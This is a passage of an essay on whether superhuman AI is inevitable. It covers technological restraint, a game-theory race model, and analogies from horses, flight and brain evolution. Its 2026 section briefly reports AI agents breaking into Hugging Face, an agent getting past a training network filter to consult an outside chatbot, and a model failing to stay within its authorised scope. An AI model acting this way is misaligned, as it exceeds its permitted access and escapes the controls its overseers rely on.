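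This history partly supports both sides, since nobody prevented the first bomb but governments did prevent most of the expected spread. Some of the countries that held back had a partial substitute in the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The first builder matters most for the claim that machines will surpass us, because one such machine would make it true. One machine may also be enough to cause serious harm. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power stations are about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, limiting AI as successfully as governments have limited nuclear weapons would not be enough.

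The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed almost completely. It classified encryption software as a munition, promoted a chip with a back door for the government, and investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of the email encryption program PGP, for three years before dropping the case. Supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, which they could legally export. The restrictions delayed the use of strong encryption in some products but didn't prevent it, and no substitute replaced it.

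Encryption was hard to control because one person could write it and anyone could copy it. Training a frontier AI model, by contrast, takes enormous data centres. But the finished model is a file, and a thief or a careless developer can spread it as easily as PGP. Governments will therefore find it much easier to control such a system before training than afterwards.

Human cloning is the hardest case for technological determinists to explain. Scientists in Edinburgh produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and President Clinton soon declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning. In 1998 Richard Seed, an American physicist, said, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will", according to *the myth of technological inevitability*. Nearly three decades later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned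 monkeys, so the obstacle to cloning humans is probably not just technical.

Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. We have known how to do it for only about a generation, so they think our restraint is weak evidence about technologies with immediate benefits.

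This is a good reply in the case of AI. A frontier developer can start earning money from a new model on the day it is released, but a child cloned in 1998 would be 28 in 2026, perhaps just finishing a doctorate, and a copy of a great physicist's genes might not produce another great physicist. Most couples who want a child also have other options, so few people had much reason to break the taboo on cloning. The taboo is therefore weak evidence that people could resist something as lucrative as AI.

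But the reply weakens the claim of inevitability. If people can leave a feasible technology alone for a generation, the order in which technologies arrive isn't fixed, and cloning was not inevitable within any period up to about 28 years. Barnett and colleagues also don't say how long the restraint would have to last to count against their claim, and without such a limit, Drago's complaint is justified.

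AI Impacts' other two cases involve larger sums. Cooling the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

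AI Impacts itself raises the best objection to these examples, which is that it isn't clear who could have profited. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and a drug company might not have earned much more by being a month earlier. AI developers, however, can charge their customers directly. The geoengineering taboo was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

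None of these is a clear case of everyone giving up a technology that was quick, irreplaceable and profitable for its builders. They therefore don't refute the determinists' rule, although it rests on rather few examples. In nearly all of those examples, the builders expected to benefit from what they built. Borretti denies that this is true of superintelligence. He thinks it would make the economy grow explosively, but that humans, including the builders, might not be alive to benefit.

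### The race as a game

A simple game makes this disagreement easier to see. Two developers, or two governments, each choose whether to build a superintelligence or refrain. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| What the players do | If only the advantage counts | If building also costs each player 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One builds | 5 for the builder, 0 for the other | 1 for the builder, −4 for the other |
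| Both build | 1 each | −3 each |

In the middle column, if one player refrains, the other gets 5 by building and 3 by refraining. If one player builds, the other gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. Building is better in either case, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Both players therefore build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people have in mind when they say that China will build the machine if America doesn't.

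The right-hand column subtracts 4 from both players' payoffs whenever either builds, because the machine might harm everyone. If one player refrains, the other now gets 1 by building and 3 by refraining. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, because neither player gains by breaking it. But mutual building is also stable. If one player builds, the other gets −3 by building and −4 by refraining, because the harm comes either way and building still brings some benefit.

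Which of these outcomes happens depends on what each player expects the other to do. Let b be the probability that a player assigns to the rival building. Refraining is then worth 3(1 − b) − 4b on average, or 3 − 7b, and building is worth (1 − b) − 3b, or 1 − 4b. Refraining is better when b is below two-thirds, so a player who thinks the rival is 50% likely to build should refrain, and one who thinks it is 80% likely should build.

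This result fits Fisher and Severini's argument that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. In the game, a player who believes the other will build has a reason to build too, even though both would be better off if neither did. Keep the Future Human calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". That description fits the right-hand column but not the middle one, where each player would build even if it fully trusted the other not to.

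The players also have to agree about the danger. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each of them 40 points. Someone who thinks that building has a 10% chance of causing one should subtract 4 from the payoff for building and be willing to refrain. Someone who puts the chance at 4% should subtract only 1.6. That leaves a lone builder with 3.4, which is more than 3, so building is dominant again. Borretti argues that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can people in China. He may be right, but an agreement could still fail if one side puts the chance at 10% and the other at 4%.

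Each player must also be able to check what the other is doing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. Players who deal with each other repeatedly can do better, since each can threaten to start building if the other does. This threat won't work if whoever builds first gets a permanent lead, as many people expect with superintelligence.

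### How long would a ban last?

Even a ban that both sides want could eventually fail. If it had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 36% chance of surviving 50 years and a 13% chance of surviving 100. It would more likely than not fail within 35 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, it would need a yearly risk of no more than about 0.1%.

A ban is certain to fail eventually if its yearly risk of failure stays constant, however small that risk is. This may seem to support determinism, but the risk can change. If it halves every decade, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, the ban has about a 67% chance of lasting for ever. If it doubles every decade instead, starting from 2%, the ban has a 24% chance of surviving for 30 years and less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving for 50.

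A ban could become easier or harder to maintain over time. Inspectors gain experience, and a rule that people have obeyed for 30 years can come to seem natural. AI Impacts thinks that social norms strongly influence whether people pursue a technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. But better chips and methods would make a forbidden machine cheaper to build every year, and a ban on the machine wouldn't necessarily stop those improvements.

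A ban that eventually fails may still be worth having. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described "technodeterminist", points out that not all water is in the ocean, and that some has been frozen for more than a million years. The essay also compares how Britain's colonies became independent. All of them were probably going to leave, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India was partitioned. Barnett and colleagues admit that barriers can delay a technology, but treat this as a minor concession. Yet a delay of 35 years would be most of a working life, and researchers could use it to learn how to control the machines.

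### What happened in 2026

OpenAI paused or delayed some of its work several times in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's August article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

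OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's revenue was below its own targets that autumn, so the decision is evidence against the idea that a company can't turn down an immediate reward.

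However, OpenAI was pausing training to make repairs and intended to resume once it had better safeguards. It released other models that autumn. Among its rivals, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, as 9to5Google reported. The pause may have delayed OpenAI's next model, but there is little sign that it delayed other companies' models.

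Anthropic had openly made that point in February. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its new policy dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is how a player in the right-hand column behaves when it expects the other to build. The policy may be sensible for one company, but if every company adopts it, none will stop in a close race.

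Appeals to the whole industry have had little visible effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, used an open letter to ask developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading developer agreed. In October 2025 the group asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely, but the companies continued their work.

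In September 2026, a call to slow AI development came from inside the industry, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

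Evaluators could tell each company what the others are doing. They don't slow anything down by themselves, but in the game that information can make restraint possible. Support for an industry-wide slowdown was not unanimous. Mark Zuckerberg implied that it wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, much of it for computing. A company can want everyone to slow down and still prepare to race in case they don't, but its rivals will see those preparations.

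Governments went no further than the companies. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. It concerns how companies supervise their work rather than how fast they do it. The same week, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that the president did not want to slow AI down.

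The United States and China did at least start to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither country agreed to refrain from building anything, but such talks could lower each side's estimate of b, because it is hard to trust a rival you never speak to.

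### Does it help that there are so few builders?

Borretti thinks the structure of the AI industry is enough to refute inevitability. By his count there are only two frontier companies, both in the same city, and only America and China are in the race. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He thinks it would have been much easier to argue that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, since even North Korea built them.

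Drago makes a similar point about people. He reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer to about $1.5 billion before the researcher accepted. If so few people can advance the technology, it matters when they refuse. But this example also shows that a company with enough money can sometimes change their minds.

An agreement is more likely to hold when fewer developers have to keep it. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement in a given year, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two developers, 53% for six, and 12% for twenty. Borretti's count of two is probably too low, because Google and several Chinese companies also train very capable models. But even ten developers would be far easier to watch than the thousands of programmers who spread encryption.

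AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. But it warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are.

The number of builders is also likely to grow. Suppose that reaching a certain level of ability costs $100 billion today and the cost halves every year. After ten years it would be about $100 million, which thousands of companies and nearly every government could afford. The yearly risk of failure in the ban calculation would then rise unless enforcement improved at least as quickly. Restraint is therefore easiest to arrange while the technology is extremely expensive, although there is also the least proof of danger at that stage.

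Borretti expects regulation to be feasible partly because AI companies have "little political power with which to oppose" it. In 2026 this looked doubtful. Six of the largest technology companies negotiated their obligations at the White House and agreed to promises that nobody can enforce. Although a small group of companies is easier to regulate, it can also organise against regulation more easily, and each member has a great deal of money at stake.

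## What does the replacement of animal transport by engines show?

People who expect machines to out-think us often point to how engines replaced horses. Engineers didn't have to copy animals to do this. Cars have no legs and airliners don't flap their wings, yet vehicles beat animals at speed, load and range, and do nearly all the paid work that horses and oxen used to do. If thinking is like moving, engineers won't have to copy the brain either, and machines that work on different principles will surpass us and take over our paid work. In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that workers might be replaced as farm horses were.

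The comparison bears mainly on premises 1 and 2, that human cognition isn't the best possible and that people can build something better. How much it supports them depends on what happened to horses and on whether thinking is like moving in the ways that mattered to that outcome.

### How the horse lost its job

American census-takers counted farm horses and mules for more than a century. *Horses and Mules*, a USDA table in the 1959 agricultural census, covers the 48 contiguous states and includes donkeys and foals.

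| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | |
| 1880 | 12.2 million | +181% |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | +77% |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | +17% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | −61% |

The census missed the true peak because it fell between two counts. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts it at 26.7 million in 1918.

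The top half of the table shows that a better machine does not always displace an animal quickly. By 1900 steam locomotives had been faster and stronger than horses for two generations, yet farms had five times as many horses as in 1840. Much of this growth came from the settlement of the West. But railways also created work for horses, because trains could carry wheat across a continent but couldn't plough fields or bring the crop to the station. On farms, steam engines threshed grain and pulled a very small number of ploughs, while animals provided most of the power, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

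Engines replaced horses in cities first. Olmstead and Rhode report that the number of horses off farms fell by 89% in 15 years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Farms took almost 40 years, from 1920 to 1959, to lose a similar share of theirs. Cars and lorries replaced the horses in towns, and tractors replaced most of those in the country. American farmers had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

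Farms were slower to replace horses, partly because the early tractor could do only some of a horse's jobs. The huge machine could plough and harrow but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn or cotton without crushing the plants, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep horses for the rest of the season. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among row crops, and it could also power the implements it towed. General-purpose models made up 38% of tractor sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers introduced on its new models in 1932, let farmers use tractors for hauling and move them easily between distant fields. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them.

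Another reason is that a farmer with a healthy team had already paid for it, so he would compare the full price of a tractor with only the cost of keeping his horses. As his neighbours switched, horses and feed also became cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode therefore treat the change as a problem of when to replace equipment, and conclude that it was much faster than a count of horses suggests. Their figures offer some support for this, because the total number of farm horses and mules peaked in 1918, but the number old enough to work (three years and over) kept rising until 1923. Farmers seem to have cut back on breeding before they cut back on working animals.

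Farm size also affected how long animals stayed in use. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) found that mules lasted longest in the South, where labour was cheap and a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its implements. Many small farms eventually merged into larger ones that could use machinery more economically.

Where a tractor suited the farm, the savings were large. Csorba cites a wartime study in which, for certain jobs, tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half compared with mules. A mature horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding American horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode, and farmers could use the freed land to grow food for people. By 1944 tractors were saving about 760 million hours a year on animal care alone.

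In exchange, farmers gave up animals that could feed from their own fields and produce their own replacements. The Horse Association of America argued that losing this self-sufficiency had bankrupted many farms in the early 1920s. But in 1955 farmers spent about $2.2 billion on buying, fuelling and repairing tractors, which was only about 6% of their production and living expenses, so two of the horse's most impressive abilities were worth rather little to the people who paid for its work.

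In 1956 almost half of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. They were as good at farm work as their grandparents had been. The number of horses has since recovered somewhat, and people now keep them mostly because they like them. A government survey in January 1999 counted 5.3 million horses and related animals, on and off farms.

### Why aeroplanes arrived when they did

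The history of the horse shows what happens after a good enough machine exists. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, uses flight to ask what had to happen before one could exist. He imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who predicts that flying machines will arrive soon after engines match bird muscle in power per kilogram. A sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or how they steer, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them.

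The optimist would have been right. Kokotajlo and a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, plotted the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines and found that powered flight began at about the time engines matched the ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw any data, which makes the finding a little more impressive. However, Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines, most of the steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that these limitations change the overall result.

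Simple mechanics explains why the ratio matters. In level flight an aircraft's lift equals its weight, mg, where m is its mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If lift is k times drag, then drag is mg/k, and the power needed to overcome it at speed v is

P = mgv/k.

An aircraft roughly like the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 weighs 340 kg with its pilot and flies at 13 metres a second with k equal to 7. It needs 340 × 9.8 × 13 / 7, or about 6,200 watts, ignoring propeller losses. An engine that produced 20 watts per kilogram would weigh 310 kg, leaving only 30 kg for the wings, frame and pilot. At 100 watts per kilogram, the engine would weigh 62 kg, which makes the aircraft possible.

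Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on engines. This is plausible, but his graph doesn't establish it. Doubling k halves the power required, and designers raised k by studying wings, so better understanding could have made up for a weaker engine. A stronger engine also wouldn't have solved the problem of control. Otto Lilienthal, the best glider pilot of the 1890s, died after his glider stalled.

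For minds, Kokotajlo's optimist thinks the key variables are the size of a neural network and how long it trains. Once developers can train networks as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, the optimist expects them to work out the details within a few years. Kokotajlo is discussing transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could still be worse than people at some things.

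If flight is a good guide, we can infer very little about how long AI will take from how mysterious the brain is. People flew before they understood much about birds. Evolution would also have favoured a compact, intricate brain even if a simple one ten times as large worked as well, because the larger brain would use ten times the energy and make birth very difficult. A sceptic therefore has to name something that brains have and machines lack, such as an ability to learn from little data, and show that it is necessary and hard to engineer.

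But we can't use flight to predict when such a machine will arrive, because we have no equation for thinking that corresponds to P = mgv/k. An engineer can use that formula to work out which quantity limits an aircraft and how much of it would be enough. Nobody can do this calculation for a mind, and Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague. Two people could accept everything he says about birds and still disagree by decades about when AI will get there. He calls the precedent "weak evidence" and says he would like to know whether flight is typical of attempts to build something that biology already has.

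### Do aeroplanes fly better than birds?

An airliner is faster and stronger than a bird, but the two are much closer in energy efficiency. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) scored two animals and nine machines by multiplying mass by distance and dividing by the energy used. A score of 1 kg·m/J means one joule moves one kilogram one metre.

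*Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won." The best animal, the wandering albatross, scored 1.4 to 3.0, and the best machine, the Boeing 747-400, scored 0.39 to 0.83. The albatross was therefore about 1.7 to 7.7 times as efficient. The Boeing beat the monarch butterfly, and its average score was about 15 times that of the Wright Flyer.

This verdict depends a lot on the wind. In *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, Fernandez (2020) divided the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the 0.050 kilojoules of food energy it burns each second, then multiplied the result, 240 metres per kilojoule, by the bird's mass. The calculation leaves out the energy that albatrosses take from moving air. They can use both wind and waves to keep soaring (Maywar, Phillips and colleagues, *Differential impacts of wind and waves on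 albatross flight performance*).

The formula for level flight gives a rough estimate of how much the wind helps an albatross. The energy needed per metre is the drag, mg/k, divided by e, the share of the fuel's energy that pushes the aircraft forward. The score is therefore ke/g. A large airliner has a lift-to-drag ratio (k) of about 17 and an e of about 0.35, which gives 0.61, the same as AI Impacts' average for the Boeing. An albatross has a k of about 20 and muscles that are about 30% efficient, which also gives 0.61. Its measured average is 2.2, so the wind probably supplies most of the energy for its flight. In still air, the albatross and the airliner might score about the same.

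In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar-powered aircraft, and reversed its verdict. The Zephyr scored 111.7, about 50 times the albatross's average. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) calculates this score by dividing a flight of 56,000 km by the 37.6 megajoules the aircraft's batteries store (24 kg at 435 watt-hours per kilogram), then multiplying the result, 1.49 metres per joule, by its mass of 75 kg.

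The 37.6 megajoules is only one battery charge, and the Zephyr recharges its batteries from the sun so that it can fly at night, according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*. That page also gives the length of the flight as 26 days, but it lasted 64 days, according to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) and New Atlas' *Unexpected end to Zephyr 8's record-smashing 64-day endurance flight*, which also gives the distance. If the Zephyr used one full charge a day, its score falls to 111.7/64, or about 1.7, which is within the albatross's range. Counting the solar power that drove the motors directly during the day would lower the score further.

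The reversal therefore depends on leaving sunlight out of the Zephyr's energy use. This is defensible, since the albatross's wind isn't counted either, but then the score no longer measures how well either of them uses energy. The Zephyr also averaged only about 36 km an hour and can't carry passengers. And if the test is distance per unit of energy, regardless of mass, the monarch butterfly still beats the Zephyr by a factor of about 200. Whether engineers have surpassed evolution at flight depends on which measure is used.

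### Why robots with better parts ran worse

Walking and running are a second case of the kind Kokotajlo wanted, and it turned out differently. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, compared legged robots with animals and found that animals had greater range, agility and robustness. One robot, Ranger, had walked 65 km on a single charge, using half as much energy for its weight as a walking person, but the track was smooth and a small rock could have made it fall.

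Burden and colleagues compared the parts of animals and robots to find out why animals did better. The numbers below come from their article and from Burden (2024), *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*.

| Subsystem | Where animals lead | Where machines lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat supplies 6.7 kWh per kg, against 2.7 for a petrol engine and 0.2 for a battery | Batteries deliver 10.9 kW per kg, against 1.2 for metabolism; a petrol tank refills far faster than a stomach |
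| Frame | Bone has fine internal structures that resist cracking | Carbon fibre is about seven times as stiff as bone for its density, and six times as strong |
| Actuation | Muscle produces high torque without gears and fits into awkward shapes | Electric motors deliver 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kg, against 50 to 350 for muscle |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch sensors, while a robot has around ten strain sensors | Strain gauges detect far smaller changes; cameras and eyes are about equal |
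| Control | A human brain has 86 billion neurons, against at most a million in the brain-like chips compared | Signals take at least a thousand times as long to travel through a nerve as through a network cable |

With few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the biological ones or better. Burden and colleagues concluded that animals run better than robots because their parts work better together. They suspect that engineers couldn't make a cyborg run as well as an animal even if it had the best of both, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones and fast cables for nerves. Combining parts is hard, they say, because engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, improving one part can make another work less well, and the whole can behave in ways that nobody could predict from the parts. There are also far too many combinations to try them all.

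The paper argues by elimination, and its cyborg is only a thought experiment. Its comparison of brains with chips is also narrow, because most robots run on ordinary computers. Still, the paper counts against the idea of a key variable. Motors had overtaken muscle in power per kilogram long before 2024, yet legged robots hadn't overtaken animals. Kaushik Jayaram, a co-author, told CU Boulder (2024) that "as an engineer, it is kind of upsetting". After two centuries of engineering, people had put spacecraft on Mars but had not built a robot that could clearly beat an animal across natural ground.

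Robots have improved quickly since then, at least on roads. In April 2025, the fastest humanoid robot in a Beijing half-marathon took about two hours and forty minutes and needed several fresh batteries, while the men's winner took just over an hour. A year later, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor reportedly finished the same event in a little over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record of about 57. Motors and batteries don't improve that much in a year, so much of the gain probably came from using them better, as Burden and colleagues had recommended. They were also optimistic about robots in the long run, partly because engineers can copy an improvement from one robot to another, while animals can't inherit traits from distantly related species.

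That robot averaged about 25 km an hour on a paved course, which is slow for a horse. A half-marathon doesn't test whether a runner can cross mud and rubble or keep going after losing a leg, as many insects and lizards can. So robots may now have passed people in timed races, but animals keep much of the advantage that Burden and colleagues described.

### How far does the comparison extend to thinking?

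The comparison works best where the result can be measured. A farmer could count the acres he ploughed in a day and what they cost him, so he could see that the tractor was better without understanding how horses work. The results of some thinking, such as playing chess or processing invoices, can be measured in a similar way. But nobody has a unit for good judgement, or for knowing which question to ask, so a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is better at these than a person. Even in flight, where every quantity has a unit, whether the animal or the machine did better depended on the measure chosen.

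People also helped engines replace animals by paving roads, drilling for oil, building filling stations and merging small farms into large ones. On a mountain path with no fuel for sale, a mule is still better than a lorry. We may do something similar for machine cognition by putting records into a form that software can read or dividing a job into steps that a computer can check. Machines could then take over work that they would have done badly in its original form. This would be a real economic change, but it would result partly from people rearranging the work.

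Motor vehicles still needed human help after the roads were built. A horse heals its own cuts, finds its own footing and reproduces. A lorry does none of these things, so mechanics repair it, drivers steer it and factory workers build its successor. The vehicle and these people together replaced the horse. Likewise, an AI system could take over most paid office work while people still chose its goals, noticed its mistakes and dealt with the cases it couldn't handle. That would fit the precedent well without requiring a machine that surpassed humans in every domain.

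Transport therefore supports two of the weaker senses of "surpass": machines can outperform us at particular tasks that we know how to measure, and they can replace us in much of our paid work. It gives little support to the claim that a single machine will do everything better than a person, since no single vehicle does everything better than a horse. It gives even less support to the claim that machines will outdo humanity as a whole. It also doesn't show that any of this is inevitable. The Horse Association of America could complain about tractors but couldn't stop farmers from buying them, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if someone with the power to stop them had tried.

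The comparison may be too cautious in one respect, because a machine like the one Good imagined could design its own successor, which a lorry can't do. The remaining gaps could then close much faster than they did in transport, where people had to do all the designing.

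## Is the human brain close to the best possible design?

Premise 1 is that human cognition is not the best that is physically possible. How much better a mind could be depends on how the human brain evolved and on what we want a mind to be good at, just as whether birds or aeroplanes fly better depends on the measure.

### What natural selection optimises

Natural selection favours genes that lead to more surviving descendants, including the descendants of relatives who share those genes. The human brain evolved mostly among hunter-gatherers, so a gene for better thinking spread only if, on balance, it helped them raise more children. The ability to prove theorems about prime numbers probably did little to help them do so.

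In a 2013 paper, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues showed that larger brains have drawbacks in guppies. They bred some fish for larger brains and others for smaller ones, and after two generations the two groups' brains differed in size by about 9%. The large-brained females did better on a test of number learning, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. In the wild, selection could easily have favoured smaller brains, even if that meant worse learning.

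Human intelligence may also have had too little time to evolve to its peak. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since our ancestors became cleverer gradually and started one as soon as they could. It is doubtful that they started one that promptly, because people with brains as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anybody farmed. Something other than intelligence, such as the climate or the number of people, may have caused the delay.

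### Energy, birth and slow nerves

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The Wisdom of Nature*, an essay on human enhancement (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008). In newborns, it uses about 60%. An adult at rest uses roughly 100 watts, so the brain runs on about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day. A brain twice as large that used energy at the same rate per gram would need another 410 kilocalories a day, or about four bananas. Most people today could easily eat that much more, but needing to do so could have been fatal in a bad season on the savannah.

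A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the pelvis can't widen much without making it harder to walk upright. Some anthropologists think the mother's energy supply limits a baby's growth before birth more than her pelvis does. Caesarean sections and plentiful food relax both limits. But a bigger brain alone wouldn't make us much cleverer. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so differences in size account for only about 11% of the variation in ability (0.33² = 0.11).

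Signals in the brain are slow. The fastest axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and many thin ones carry them at only about one. In an axon without insulation, speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, which fills 16 times the space. At 10 metres a second, a signal needs 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 cm long. Light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 km in that time, so a machine spread across a continent could have delays between its parts no longer than those in a brain.

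Neurons also fire slowly. Some can fire several hundred times a second, but the average is closer to once a second, partly because each signal uses energy. Transistors switch billions of times a second. The brain makes up for much of this difference by using an enormous number of connections at once, so faster transistors don't by themselves put machines ahead in thinking.

In 1962 Good suggested that neurons might already be as small as noise allows. He was roughly right about axons. Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres would fire at random, because the protein channels in its wall sometimes open by chance. The thinnest axons in brains are about that wide. But whole neurons can be smaller than ours. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds have, on average, about twice as many neurons as primates with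 brains of the same mass.

All of these brains are made of the same limited materials. DNA codes for proteins, which have to work in water and can exert only weak chemical forces. Bostrom and Sandberg note that adding two carbon atoms to a diamond takes about 20 times the energy that cells get from the reaction that powers most of their chemistry. Bacteria can make microscopic crystals of metal, but they cannot join them into a wire. The human nervous system could be the best possible one made of protein and still be far slower than one made of copper and glass.

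### Wheels and retinas

Evolution can only modify what already exists, in steps that each survive selection, so earlier designs restrict later ones. This path dependence can leave a species at a local optimum, where every small change is harmful even though a large one might help. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix. We might be better off without it, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't gradually eliminate it.

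The wheel is a more famous case, since no animal rolls on wheels attached to its body. A wheel has to turn freely, but living tissue needs blood vessels and nerves, which would twist and break at the axle. A wheel could avoid this by growing with a blood supply and then dying, as a deer's antlers do. But a wheel that couldn't yet turn would only add weight to the leg, and selection would remove it long before it became useful.

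Bacteria did evolve something very like a wheel. Many of them swim by spinning a filament with a rotary motor, which is small enough to work without blood vessels. Wheels might not have helped larger animals much anyway, since legs work better on rough ground. The lack of wheels in larger animals is good evidence that evolution can't easily reach some designs, but weaker evidence that those designs would have been improvements.

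The vertebrate retina looks like a clearer mistake. Its light-sensitive cells point towards the back of the eye, so light must pass through other cells to reach them. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which gives each eye a blind spot wide enough to hide a row of ten full moons. An octopus has its light-sensitive cells in front and its nerve fibres behind, so it has no blind spot.

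The retina's layout is less faulty than it looks. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues reported that certain long cells in the guinea pig's retina guide light like optical fibres through the layers in front of the light-sensitive cells. At the centre of the human retina, where we see most sharply, those layers are pushed aside. The layout also puts the light-sensitive cells next to a layer that recycles their pigment and clears away their waste, with a rich blood supply behind it. Each eye can see most of what falls in the other's blind spot.

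Some features of the vertebrate eye may be repairs to a poor early design, and others may be real advantages of that design. Nobody has built a vertebrate eye with the retina facing the other way, so it is hard to say how much the current layout impairs our vision. Eagles have the same layout and see far better than octopuses. Likewise, removing a seemingly obvious flaw in the brain might not improve the whole.

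### Must a trait be good because it evolved?

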